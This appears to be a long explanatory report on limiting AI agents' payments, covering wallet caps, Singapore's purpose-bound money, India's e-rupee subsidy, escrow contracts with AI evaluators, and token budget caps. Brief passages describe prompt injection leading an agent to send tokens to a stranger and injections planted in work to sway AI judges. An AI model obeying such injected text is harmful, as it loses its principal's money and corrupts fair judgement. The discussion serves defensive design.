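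| Human approval before the first payment to a seller | Every seller paid so far | Fake or unwanted sellers | Someone must answer each request |
| No second purchase of the same thing within an hour | What each payment bought | Duplicate purchases | Needs a reliable description of the purchase |

The last two rules are based on examples from InfoQ. The duplicate rule would have prevented most of the rainfall purchases, but it is the hardest to enforce because the wallet would need the agent or the seller to describe the product, and either could be wrong. The rule would also block an agent from deliberately buying two forecasts to compare them.

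Requiring approval for new sellers is easier to enforce, but Papper wants agents to explore "dozens or hundreds of services", which could mean hundreds of approval requests. A cap for each seller interferes less with exploration. It would be particularly useful in Coinbase's x402 catalogue, where an agent that tries many listings may pay the same recipient repeatedly. Ling and colleagues found that two payment addresses accounted for 77% of the catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base.

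Keeping these records on a blockchain costs money. Ling and colleagues estimate network fees of about $355,583 for the 136.7 million payments they studied, roughly a quarter of a cent each, although a second estimate based on more samples is about a tenth of a cent. For a request priced at a tenth of a cent, either fee would be about as much as the request itself or more, and a contract that updates extra records for every payment would cost more still. A company's server can store the same history very cheaply. A reasonable compromise is to limit total spending through the wallet's balance or a contract and enforce the more detailed rules on a server.

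The records also have to be up to date. Suppose the research agent has spent $9.70 of its $10 daily limit and sends five 20-cent payment requests at once. If the wallet checks all five before it updates the total, each appears to bring spending to only $9.90, so the wallet approves them all and the agent spends $10.70. InfoQ reports that Cloudflare had not published how its allowance handles parallel payments.

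The wallet can prevent this by reserving the money as part of the check, so that it checks the next request against the new total. The wallet then has to handle requests one at a time, which may slow down an agent that makes many small purchases. If the seller can charge up to a maximum, the wallet must reserve the maximum and release the rest later. Reserving money during the check matters even more when settlement is delayed. A Circle service collects signed x402 payments and settles the net amounts in batches, so a wallet that counted only settled payments could let the agent sign for far more than its cap.

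### How much agents pay this way

Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reported in March that Circle and Stripe were building for a future in which agents make millions of payments a day. Two weeks earlier, a Citrini Research scenario in which agents avoided card fees had briefly pushed shares of Visa, Mastercard and American Express down by as much as 5%.

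Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million x402 payments on Base in November 2025, more than two million a day. But in one campaign that month, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times.

Ling and colleagues' full data cover the 280 days to 23 June 2026 and contain 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They classify 21% of the payments, with 54% of the value, as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% of the payments took place within groups of linked wallets. In one such group, a single source funded 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to a shared address, which then returned 98% of the money to the source. The researchers do not claim that all such activity is fake, since a platform managing wallets for real customers could produce similar patterns.

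Inflating the transaction count is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees, and it can be worthwhile because public rankings use that count. Payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, although some of the large groups were also winding down around then.

Genuine independent trade over the 280 days was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that reached a service in the public catalogue from outside any linked group. The upper figure includes everything that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious. McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* estimates that actual stablecoin payments of all kinds totalled $390 billion in 2025. Even the upper figure, scaled to a full year, is less than 0.01% of that.

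Visa and the data company Artemis report $15.0 million in x402 payments from May 2025 to 21 April 2026, after they removed the fake and test transactions they could identify. This figure covers several blockchains and 109.6 million payments, for an average of about 14 cents. (Visa's article calls the average "a fraction of a cent", which does not fit its own totals.)

More recent figures do not suggest a boom. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049, in the 30 days before 3 August 2026. It describes no filter for wallets that pay themselves, so genuine spending may have been much lower. The average payment was 5.5 cents, and the 16,892 buyers averaged about 689 payments and $38 each. If most payments are near that average size, a one-dollar limit per transaction would rarely block a payment, and a cap on total spending would matter much more.

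Some of the buyers may not be AI agents. Ordinary programs and apps operated by people can use x402 too, and the blockchain does not record which kind of software made a payment.

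## Singapore's purpose-bound money

With card tokens and wallet rules, a bank or a program enforces the limit by refusing payments, and the dollars themselves are ordinary. Singapore has spent several years on a design that attaches the limit to the money for as long as the buyer holds it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, launched Project Orchid in November 2021 to develop the technology for a digital Singapore dollar. A year later it published its first findings and said the case for issuing a CBDC to the public was "not compelling for now", according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Report On Potential Uses Of A Purpose-Bound Digital* (2022). The trials have therefore mostly used private digital money, either tokenized bank deposits or stablecoins.

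Purpose-bound money is in effect a voucher that already contains the money. Shops might want this because ordinary vouchers require them to sign up to each scheme, process the vouchers and wait a day or two for their cash, according to Ledger Insights' *Singapore to trial purpose bound money CBDC, digital currency*.

MAS described the design in its June 2023 whitepaper. Four days later, Orchid-Dev, Liew and colleagues (2023) proposed *ERC-7291*, a draft standard for building it on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some of them work on Orchid at StraitsX, which issues XSGD, a stablecoin worth one Singapore dollar.

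### From issue to expiry

A government agency might want to give a resident 20 Singapore dollars to spend on meals at food stalls by the end of November.

1. The agency, which the standard calls the creator, sets up a contract containing the blockchain addresses of the permitted stalls. It also defines a type of token with a face value and an expiry date.
2. The agency moves 20 digital dollars into the contract. The contract locks them and issues tokens of the same value.
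3. The resident receives the tokens in a wallet.
4. To buy lunch, the resident sends five dollars' worth of tokens to a stall. The contract checks the date and looks for the stall's address on the permitted list and on a second list of banned addresses.
5. If the checks pass, the contract destroys those tokens and sends the stall five plain digital dollars.
6. At the end of November any remaining tokens stop working, and the agency can take back the money behind them.

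The permitted list controls who can open the wrapper, not who can receive the token. If the agency has made the tokens transferable, the resident can send them to an electronics shop, which receives them still wrapped and could spend them on lunch. The payment fails only if the agency has switched off transfers or banned the shop's address. The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects both transferable tokens, such as shopping-mall vouchers, and non-transferable ones, such as study grants.

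The creator keeps much of its control after the resident has the tokens. It cannot change a token type's face value or expiry date, but it can add or remove stalls at any time. The draft standard also includes a function that lets the creator withdraw all the money locked behind a token type. MAS describes this as a way to recover money from expired tokens. The draft includes an instruction for programmers to check the token's state, but expiry is not among the function's listed requirements, so a contract without an expiry check might let the creator withdraw the money behind vouchers that people were still entitled to spend.

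### Half the money in supermarkets

Orchid-Dev and colleagues divide the software into three kinds of component. The core does what every such token needs, including locking the money, checking the lists and opening the wrapper. A plug-in adds a function that only some tokens need, such as recording how people spend. A hook adds a check that can stop a payment, such as a daily limit.

In one example, a creator issues two series of tokens. Holders may spend at most half of their Series A tokens in supermarkets, while Series B has no such limit. Both series use the same core. For Series A, the creator adds a plug-in that tracks each user's supermarket spending and a hook that compares the total with the limit.

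For example, a user might receive 100 dollars in Series A and spend 40 of them in supermarkets. Another 15-dollar supermarket payment would bring the supermarket total to 55, so the hook blocks it. The hook would allow the same payment at a listed pharmacy.

Someone has to tell the plug-in which addresses belong to supermarkets and decide whether a department store with a food hall counts as one. Card issuers have the same problem with merchant category codes. The accuracy of the count also depends on how well wallets are matched to people. A contract identifies users by address, so if one person has two wallets, or can pass tokens to a friend, the plug-in needs some way to link the history across wallets.

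The bigger gap is that the contract cannot check what was bought. As with other stablecoin payments, it receives addresses and an amount but no list of items. Someone could write "rice" in a free-form data field, but the contract cannot verify whether the bag contains rice or wine. The draft mentions hooks that limit goods and services, and Ledger Insights suggested in 2023 that a token might pay only for certain brands. Either would need an oracle, a trusted outside party that reports facts to the contract. For groceries, the obvious candidate is the shop's till, but the shop also profits from selling wine and so may have an incentive to misreport the purchase. A delivery is easier to verify because a courier can report it, and one Orchid trial with Amazon released payment only when the goods arrived.

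### The trials and what came after

The first round, in late 2022, had four trials, two of which gave vouchers to the public. A larger voucher trial followed in 2023.

| Trial | Users announced | Where the vouchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Government vouchers, DBS Bank and Open Government Products, 2022 | Up to 1,000 | Six merchants |
| Festival vouchers, StraitsX and Grab, 2022 | 5,000 | Food outlets at and near the Singapore FinTech Festival |
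| Singapore Pitstop Pack, Grab, Fazz and UOB, 2023 | More than 20,000 | More than 200 outlets |

Each user in the DBS trial received 20 digital dollars, according to The Edge Singapore, and Finextra gives the figures for the trial. StraitsX (2022) describes the festival trial, in which the vouchers contained XSGD but Grab paid the shops in ordinary Singapore dollars. The Pitstop Pack was a $14 bundle of vouchers in denominations of $1, $2 and $5, which StraitsX (2023) expected buyers to use between September and December 2023.

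The sums were small. If every DBS user had spent everything, the trial would have moved 20,000 dollars, and 20,000 Pitstop users with one pack each would have spent 280,000 dollars. The organisers announced the user numbers in advance, so they measure how many people could take part. They don't show how many payments went through, how many the contracts refused, or how many refusals were mistakes, which one would want to know to judge a spending limit.

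The other two trials in the first round were closer to automated administration. OCBC Bank and the Central Provident Fund Board tested government payouts to people without bank accounts, and UOB and SkillsFuture Singapore tested training grants that went to the training provider once the conditions were met. A second round in 2023 moved further from shopping. Noordin and Lim's *MAS CBDC and tokenisation projects developments* lists trials of payments by Alipay users to Grab's merchants, finance for Amazon's suppliers and transfers between banks' corporate clients.

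It was unclear whether Singapore's shoppers needed purpose-bound money, since they already had ordinary digital vouchers that worked at approved markets and food centres. In *Singapore banks make headway on programmable digital money trials* (Huang, 2023), OCBC's Melvyn Low said that only about 30,000 people in Singapore had no bank account and that the technology would matter far more in Indonesia. He also said that the bank still had to work out the legal structures.

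Two commercial products have since appeared. In July 2025 DBS launched Programmable Rewards, which lets companies issue vouchers through the bank's payment app (DBS, 2025). The app has 2.9 million users and the vouchers can be used at more than 40,000 places, but these figures don't show how many people have used one. Two months later, Blockhead's *OKX Singapore Launches Stablecoin Payments at Grab Merchants Islandwide* (2025) reported that customers of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX could pay Grab's merchants from their stablecoins, with settlement in XSGD through the purpose-bound money framework.

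Neither product limits spending very much. The first DBS voucher works at any shop with the right payment code, and OKX's customers are spending their own money. In both, the design seems useful because it pays the merchant automatically in Singapore dollars. A pilot in Hong Kong is closer to the original idea. DBS rewarded environmentally friendly actions with vouchers that people could spend only at designated merchants. The vouchers contained a hypothetical digital Hong Kong dollar.

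### India's food subsidy

India does have a retail CBDC, the digital rupee or e-rupee, and is using it to restrict what people buy on a much larger scale. On 12 August 2026 the government announced that, from 14 August, everyone eligible for its main food subsidy in two territories, Chandigarh and Dadra and Nagar Haveli, would receive it as programmable e-rupee tokens. Prokerala's *Digital Currency-based DBT transfer under PM's food subsidy scheme to be launched* (2026) reports that the scheme follows pilots in Puducherry and Gujarat. Rediff's *Chandigarh Pioneers Digital Rupee For Welfare Delivery* (2026) reports that the tokens can buy only foodgrains, and only from authorised merchants.

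More places are due to follow. In July, *Andhra Pradesh plans digital rupee for ration distribution* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported plans for a pilot in the cities of Vijayawada and Visakhapatnam. In late August, *घर-घर पहुंचेगी डिजिटल मुद्रा* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, reported an extension to seven states, including Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous.

The tokens replace transfers to bank accounts, so recipients who could have spent the subsidy on medicine or a bus fare can now spend it only on grain. In Singapore's trials, the vouchers were an extra, and shoppers could ignore them without losing anything. A family in Chandigarh that can't use the wallet, or whose nearest shop isn't on the list, may lose part of its food. In its whitepaper, MAS asks for special care with vulnerable users and warns that people used to paper vouchers may struggle with an app,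 a warning that applies even more strongly in India.

One stated aim is to reduce leakage, meaning subsidy that never reaches its intended recipients, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre To Launch Digital Rupee-Based PMGKAY Food Subsidy Transfers* (2026). Traceable tokens should help against officials or middlemen who divert money before it arrives. They help less at the shop, because the payment record shows only that an authorised merchant received the money, and the government still relies on the merchant to hand over the grain.

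The e-rupee may have its best chance in restricted uses. In Business Today's *Will MDR on UPI give a boost to digital rupee?* (2026), Geeta Chugh of S&P Global expects UPI, India's instant payment system, to remain the main way to pay, but sees programmability as the e-rupee's key strength, particularly for subsidies and for loans with a set purpose.

### Does the money stay fungible?

MAS argues that writing rules into the money itself would split a currency into many versions that don't exchange freely for one another. Its wrapper is meant to avoid this by leaving the digital dollars inside unchanged.

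That is right for the seller, because the food stall ends up with plain digital dollars. Their value still depends on who issued them. OCBC and UOB had to run a separate trial to see whether shops could accept one bank's tokens through the other, so the wrapper doesn't make the money inside more fungible.

Twenty wrapped dollars are worth less to the holder than 20 plain dollars, because they can't pay the rent, become worthless in December, and depend on a list that the agency can shorten. Different kinds of wrapped tokens also can't be combined, so someone with three dollars in meal tokens and three in transport tokens can't buy a five-dollar lunch with them. The fragmentation that MAS wanted to keep out of the currency therefore appears in the buyer's wallet, and it gets worse with each new scheme.

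A defender could reply that a voucher is meant to be worth less than cash to its holder. That seems fair, but then the claim about fungibility should apply only to sellers. The resemblance to vouchers bothered the European Central Bank, whose Fabio Panetta said that central banks issue "money, not vouchers", as Ledger Insights reported. As with any restricted money, the household can still shift its own cash to other things.

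### If an agent held the tokens

These trials gave tokens to people and companies, not AI agents, so what follows analyzes the design rather than reporting results.

Suppose a principal locks 200 dollars of their own stablecoins in a wrapper that forty grocers can unwrap, sets it to expire in a week and gives the tokens to a shopping agent. For the agent's own purchases, the tokens restrict it about as much as a card token with a cap, an expiry date and a list of merchants. The agent can't unwrap the money for itself, but it could still spend all 200 dollars on the first morning, overpay or buy things the principal didn't want, such as wine.

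Transfers are the main danger. If the tokens are transferable, a prompt injection could cause the agent to send them to a stranger, who could then spend them at any of the forty grocers. The principal would lose the money even though the permitted list worked as designed. An agent's tokens should therefore be non-transferable by default.

The exception is delegation, where the design offers something a wallet rule doesn't. An agent might pass 50 dollars to a second agent that specialises in finding fresh fish. A rule in the first agent's wallet can't restrict plain stablecoins after they leave it, but wrapped tokens stay restricted in the second agent's wallet. The draft lets creators put conditions on transfers, so a principal could allow transfers only between named agents.

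The wrapper also opens automatically whenever tokens reach a permitted address. If the fish agent were on the list as a seller, the 50 dollars would arrive as unrestricted money, so the agent would need separate addresses for buying and selling.

Refunds could remove the restriction too. The contract destroys the tokens when the agent pays, so a grocer who gives a refund has only plain digital dollars to send back. If those dollars go to the agent's wallet, the agent can spend them anywhere. To prevent this, the principal would need to have refunds sent to their own address or have the grocer's software wrap the money again.

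Sellers or the services that process their payments would also need new software to accept the wrapped tokens. In an ordinary x402 payment, the agent signs a transfer of stablecoins it holds, but here the contract holds the stablecoins and the agent has only the wrapped tokens. For a principal who only wants to cap one agent's grocery bill, a wallet with a list of approved payees is simpler and can enforce nearly the same limits. The wrapper makes more sense when several people will hold the money in turn, or when the person setting the limit doesn't control the wallet, as with a government grant, where the limit applies to the principal as well as the agent.

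In October 2025, MAS announced BLOOM, Orchid's successor, whose intended uses include agentic payments, as Markets Media reported. Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, describe these as payments that AI agents make automatically once the conditions in a smart contract are met. In *Beyond the Hype*, StraitsX argues for ring-fenced wallets with clear limits and user permissions.

On 19 November 2026 the managing director of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would give a bank an agent's identity, its authority and the scope of its mandate. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that some customers already give agents their account logins, which Chia advised against. With the protocol, the bank would decide which transactions to allow each agent, and could do so for ordinary deposits without a wrapper.

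## Escrow between AI agents

Suppose a research agent wants a report on the heat pump market and finds another agent that will write one for 40 dollars. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and send nothing, because nobody can reverse a stablecoin payment. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can use the report and never pay. Regular trading partners deal honestly because they want future business, but these two agents may never meet again, and either could return under a new name. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that nobody can take an agent to court. The cheated party could sue the agent's principal, but probably wouldn't over 40 dollars.

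Ratings ought to help, and an Ethereum registry called ERC-8004 lets agents collect them. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in a different survey also called *SoK*, examined the registry's first 10,000 identities and found 980 feedback records covering 628 of those identities. They could read 219 of the documents behind these records, and none had a job identifier in the fields they searched, so a buyer could not match a good rating to a particular piece of work.

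Escrow means that a third party or a program holds the money until the two sides meet agreed conditions. In programmed escrow, a contract on a blockchain holds the money, and the trade moves through a series of states.

1. Funded: the buyer has moved 40 dollars into the contract, and neither side can spend them.
2. Delivered: the seller has submitted the report, or a reference to it.
3. Judged: a person or program with the authority to decide has compared the report with the order.
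4. Released or refunded: the contract has paid the seller or returned the money to the buyer.
5. Timed out: the deadline has passed without a decision, and the contract applies a default.

The escrow's default determines who loses out when someone doesn't respond. If the money goes back to the buyer, a seller can do the work and earn nothing because the judge was offline. If it goes to the seller, a buyer that doesn't object in time pays even if the work is bad.

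### Payment on delivery in Singapore

Singapore's Project Orchid considered escrow for ordinary shoppers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore argued in its 2023 whitepaper that buyers who prepay risk not receiving their goods, while merchants who accept cash on delivery risk not being paid, especially for food they cannot sell to anyone else. A purpose-bound wrapper could reassure both by showing that the buyer has set the money aside but the merchant has not yet received it.

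ZDNET's *Amazon to test escrow service in digital money pilot* reported that Amazon would test escrow with Fazz and Grab, releasing payment to merchants only after customers received their orders. Amazon describes its pilot more narrowly, as a test of WalletConnect, a protocol that would let its shop pull funds from a customer's digital wallet. It mentions payment on delivery only as a possible feature of a future system. Neither account gives figures for orders, failed deliveries or disputes, so the trial is weak evidence that escrow works. None of the four later trials that the law firm Rahmat Lim lists was about escrow.

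Parcels are also an easy case, although a courier cannot confirm that the box contains the right shoes. When a report arrives, the buyer still knows almost nothing about whether it is what they ordered.

### A job contract for agents

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), still a draft, proposes a standard escrow contract for agents on Ethereum. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator.

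The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. Once the two sides agree on a price, the client funds the job and can no longer withdraw the money on its own. The provider submits a reference to the work, such as a hash. Only the evaluator can then approve the work, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the provider has delivered, and the draft has no appeal process.

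The client can name itself as evaluator. This avoids paying a third party but removes most of the provider's protection, since the client can read the report, reject it and take the money back. A provider should check the evaluator's address before it starts work.

The draft also requires the client to state the expected price when funding the job, so that nobody can change it at the last moment. The draft's reference code omits this check and lets only the provider set the price, so the only hard limit is the allowance the client's agent gives the contract. If that allowance were 500 dollars, a provider could raise the price from 40 to 500 dollars just before the agent funded the job. The code also lets an administrator replace the contract's program, so the safety of money in escrow depends on whoever holds the administrator's key.

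*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that could be used with such a contract. Both agents sign a structured record of the terms, which neither can then change alone, and an outside escrow contract can verify the signatures. AESP holds no money. The record would at least give an evaluator agreed terms to compare the work with.

### Two deposits and no judge

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes a contract intended to work without a judge, for sales of a digital file whose hash both sides know in advance. The seller puts a deposit into the contract, and the buyer puts in the price and a deposit. The seller then sends the encrypted, signed file outside the contract.

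If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If the buyer complains, it must show the contract what the seller sent, and the contract computes the hash. If the hash is wrong, the seller loses its deposit and the buyer gets a full refund. If the hash is correct, the buyer loses its deposit and the seller still gets paid. If the buyer submits something unreadable, the contract destroys both deposits and the price. If the buyer never responds, all the money stays locked.

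In this example, a file is priced at 10 dollars and is worth 14 dollars to the buyer, and each deposit is 5 dollars. The table excludes transaction fees and the cost of producing the file.

| Seller sends | Buyer responds | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | Accepts | +10 | +4 |
| The right file | Complains anyway | +10 | −1 |
| The right file | Stays silent | −5 | −1 |
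| A wrong file | Complains | −5 | 0 |
| Gibberish | Reports it | −5 | −15 |
| Gibberish | Accepts it | +10 | −10 |

Once the right file has arrived, accepting gives the buyer

value − price = 14 − 10 = 4,

while complaining or staying silent gives

value − price − buyer's deposit = 14 − 10 − 5 = −1.

Accepting is therefore the buyer's best reply whenever its deposit is above zero. A seller that expects honest replies chooses between a gain of 10 and a loss of 5. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that, as long as both deposits are above zero, honesty on both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither side would gain by departing from at any stage. They assume that fees are negligible. If sending the acceptance costs a fee, the buyer's deposit has to be larger than the fee for accepting to remain better than staying silent.

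The last row of the table weakens the result, and the analysis does not cover it. The contract cannot establish whether the seller sent gibberish or the buyer falsely reported it, so it penalises both. A buyer that honestly reports gibberish loses 15 dollars, but one that pretends to be satisfied loses only 10. A seller that expects the buyer to choose the smaller loss can therefore expect to earn as much from gibberish as from the real file. Raising the buyer's deposit makes this worse, because the buyer then loses even more by reporting honestly.

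Deposits also use up an agent's budget. The buyer here must lock up 15 dollars to buy a 10-dollar file, so an agent with a 12-dollar cap could not make the purchase.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest that a seller could deliver physical goods in a locked box and send the key as the digital file. The contract would verify the key but not the box's contents. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) concludes that the design works only for digital goods.

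*Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow for physical goods that relies on the buyer's word. For a 10-dollar item, the buyer and seller each lock up 20 dollars. When the buyer confirms that the item has arrived, the buyer gets back 10 dollars and the seller gets 30. If the buyer never confirms, neither gets that money. An honest buyer therefore has a reason to confirm, but a dishonest one could threaten not to, and a seller with 30 dollars at stake might pay extra to get the confirmation.

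Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's design would not work for the heat pump report. The report does not exist when the agents agree on the job, so nobody can publish its hash in advance. The version that relies on the buyer's word needs no hash, but only the buyer would decide whether the report was good enough.

### Who decides whether the work is good

A program can check that a report arrived before the deadline and has the required sections, but not whether its sales figures are right or its analysis is useful. *The Agent Economy* describes a smart contract as agreement, escrow agent and court in one, but its example is a computation that comes with a cryptographic proof, which a program can verify.

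When a job has one correct answer, a program can judge it very well. Sun and colleagues ran the ERC-8183 contract on tasks that asked for the hash of a document, and staged cases in which the evaluator approved wrong answers, rejected right ones or stayed silent. When the evaluator could decide freely, the contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of the 16 correct ones. When they replaced the evaluator with a program that recomputed the hash and that the provider could call directly, the contract paid for all of the correct submissions and none of the wrong ones. Because the failures were staged, these figures show what the contract permits, not how often evaluators fail. The program's check used 3 to 21 times as much paid computation on the blockchain as an ordinary approval, depending on the length of the document.

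For work that needs judgement, Sun and colleagues had 14 AI models score 120 answers to ordinary requests. Human raters had found 48 good enough and 72 not. Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model, approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and held back only 4 of the 48 good ones. The larger Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 poor answers and held back 19 good ones, and Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 and held back 25. These stricter judges would have protected clients better but left many honest providers unpaid. GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on 39 answers, mostly because it reached its output limit before it finished. Under ERC-8183, each of those cases would have ended in a refund.

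Stronger models may well judge better, but the escrow contract adds no protection against a bad judge. When Sun and colleagues passed the verdicts to the contract, all 3,840 settlements followed them, whether or not the human raters would have agreed.

An AI evaluator also has to read the work, so a provider can plant a prompt injection in it. Money can bias any evaluator, human or AI. In the ERC-8183 reference code, for example, the evaluator's fee comes out of the payment to the provider, so the evaluator gets no fee if it rejects the work.

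**Panels.** Several judges are not necessarily safer than one, because AI models often make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues formed committees from eight of their models. The median committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers, whether it had one member or seven. The voting rule mattered more than the committee's size. Two models that both had to agree approved 17 poor answers. Adding a third reduced this to 13 when all three had to agree, but raised it to 34 when two votes were enough.

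They also give a formula for how much a larger committee helps. If *n* judges make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the committee is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With seven judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 7 / 4, or 1.75. Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of the seven would be wrong about 3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority can be wrong at least 10% of the time, however many judges join.

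Bribery is a separate problem, and deposits can make it more expensive. If a cheating provider would gain *g*, needs *t* approvals, and each false approval has a probability *q* of costing the judge its deposit, the deposit must be greater than

g / (t × q).

For the 40-dollar report, with three approvals needed and a 20% chance of a penalty, each judge would have to put up more than 66 dollars. The formula also needs evidence that a vote was false, which may not exist when the dispute is about quality.

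| Judge | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Network fees | One transaction | Can check only what someone has defined exactly |
| Client | Almost nothing | As fast as the client answers | Gains by rejecting good work |
| AI evaluator | One or more model calls | Seconds | Wrong approvals and refusals, prompt injection |
| Human expert | Paid reading time | Hours or days | Inconsistency, personal interest |
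| Panel | Several fees, perhaps deposits | Seconds for AI, days for people | Shared errors, bribery |

There is little evidence on how quickly work can be checked and disputes settled. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, the developers of ThoughtProof, a tool that has several models check a piece of work, say a check takes 2 to 5 seconds. In their own test, three models agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline ones, the kind most likely to cause disputes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of human review, in which a three-person panel has 72 hours to settle a dispute over a payment of 340,000 euros. That delay is reasonable for such a large sum but would be too long for a 40-dollar report.

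Some designs rely on the seller's records. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) uses the seller's order or booking system to determine whether delivery happened and how much the buyer can get back. An independent arbiter is optional. This is cheap and fits hotel bookings, where the system already records cancellations. But the seller has a financial interest in the outcome, so a buyer who doesn't trust the seller would need the arbiter.

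*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes using judges only when the two sides disagree. The worker puts up a deposit, and the work is presumed good unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. A panel of human experts or AI agents then decides any dispute that software cannot settle. This seems the best starting point for jobs like the report, because most trades would never need a judge. However, the client's agent has to notice bad work before the period ends.

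### When escrow costs too much

Gong argues that payment systems for agents are worth having only if they reduce the combined cost of coordination, verification and accountability. For escrow, a rough test is whether

chance of a bad trade × price > cost of escrow.

This is generous to escrow, since it assumes that escrow prevents every loss.

An ERC-8183 job takes at least five transactions: creating it, setting the price, funding it, submitting the work and approving it. At a tenth of a cent each, Ling and colleagues' lower estimate for a simple x402 payment, five transactions cost half a cent. If 2% of trades go wrong, the expected loss on a one-cent weather forecast is a fiftieth of a cent, so escrow would cost 25 times as much as it could save. Excluding any fee for a judge, it would break even at a price of 25 cents.

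The judge soon becomes the larger cost. A human expert who charges 60 dollars an hour and reads for 20 minutes costs 20 dollars, or half the price of the heat pump report. If the expert checked every job and 2% went wrong, escrow would save money only on jobs priced above about 1,000 dollars. If the expert checked only the 2% that went wrong, the average cost would fall to 40 cents a job and the threshold to about 20 dollars. Needless complaints would raise the threshold.

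An agent making very small purchases can limit its losses by buying one item at a time and leaving a seller after the first bad delivery. If it buys forecasts for one cent each, each dishonest seller gets one cent, but the agent still needs a cap on total spending in case it meets many of them. Sellers and platforms can also group small jobs together. One participant in the ERC-8183 discussion, who has run a similar system since December 2025, records small tasks as credits outside the blockchain and settles only higher-value work on it.

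## Budget caps on AI agents and what they bound

A budget cap limits the total an agent may spend on a task or over a period. An agent can exceed its cap without buying anything, because running the model costs money. Model providers charge by the token, here meaning a short fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so an agent that keeps retrying a failed step keeps adding to the bill.

*Token Budgets* catalogues 63 user-reported overruns from 2023 to 2026. Sajjad Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports, including the 63 overruns. In most of the others, developers acknowledged that their software had no working cap, or users asked for one. Because Khan searched for failures, the catalogue can't show how common they are, but it does show that they recur in independently developed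 projects.

Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27. In 22, the main problem was that users couldn't see the true cost. In 13, the text the model had to process kept growing, in 12 the software had no proper cap, and 11 arose when agents handed work to other agents. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with Khan. Some single calls were also very large. In one case, a component meant to track an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model at once.

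The largest recorded loss, about $2,150, dominates the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Qing Ye and Jing Tan open *Agent Contracts* with a secondhand account of a company billed $47,000 after two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

### Stopping an agent before it overspends

Ye and Tan's remedy is a monitor outside the agent. It adds up what the agent has used after each action and halts it once the total crosses the limit. The difficulty is that a provider reports a call's full usage only when the call has finished. Suppose an agent with a 10-dollar budget has spent $9.90 and starts a call that will cost 3 dollars. The monitor sees a total below the cap, lets the call begin, and learns afterwards that the agent has spent $12.90. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the guarantee is therefore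 only

total spending < cap + cost of the most expensive call.

In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it. They still report zero violations across that set of 50 trials, because they counted a violation only when the budgets given to the agents added up to more than the total budget.

Ye and Tan's main experiment used 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it. Under a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without one, they had no token limit and six rounds. The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence for limiting agents but weak evidence for the token cap, because the reported variance is too small for any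 of the limited runs to have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the other limits and from telling the agents how much budget they had left.

Khan prevents the overshoot by reserving money before each call, as a wallet can for parallel payments. The software estimates the most the call could cost, reserves that amount, and refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. With this check, the agent with 10 cents left could not have started its 3-dollar call.

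Khan's software was compared with five existing tools on a task that kept retrying. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and Khan's software never did. The runs were nearly identical, so they are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent tests. Three of the five tools counted steps, which is a poor measure of cost when one step can be far more expensive than another. The other two counted dollars, but only after each call. For a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates worked just as well as Khan's software.

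Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times a call's actual cost, so an agent may have to stop while it still has money. The estimate also fails for models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning, because the limit on answer length does not restrict that reasoning.

A cap that works can still waste money, because agents that hit a usage limit leave interactions unfinished after the principal has paid for the tokens (*Teaming Up with AI*, 2026). In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) reserve part of the budget so that an agent that has to stop can leave notes for whoever continues. They also checked their own work for declared limits that nothing enforced and found six.

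### When an agent hands out its budget

If an agent can pass work to sub-agents, the cap has to cover them too. Ye and Tan's rule is that the sub-agents' budgets *b* must sum to no more than the parent's budget *B*:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

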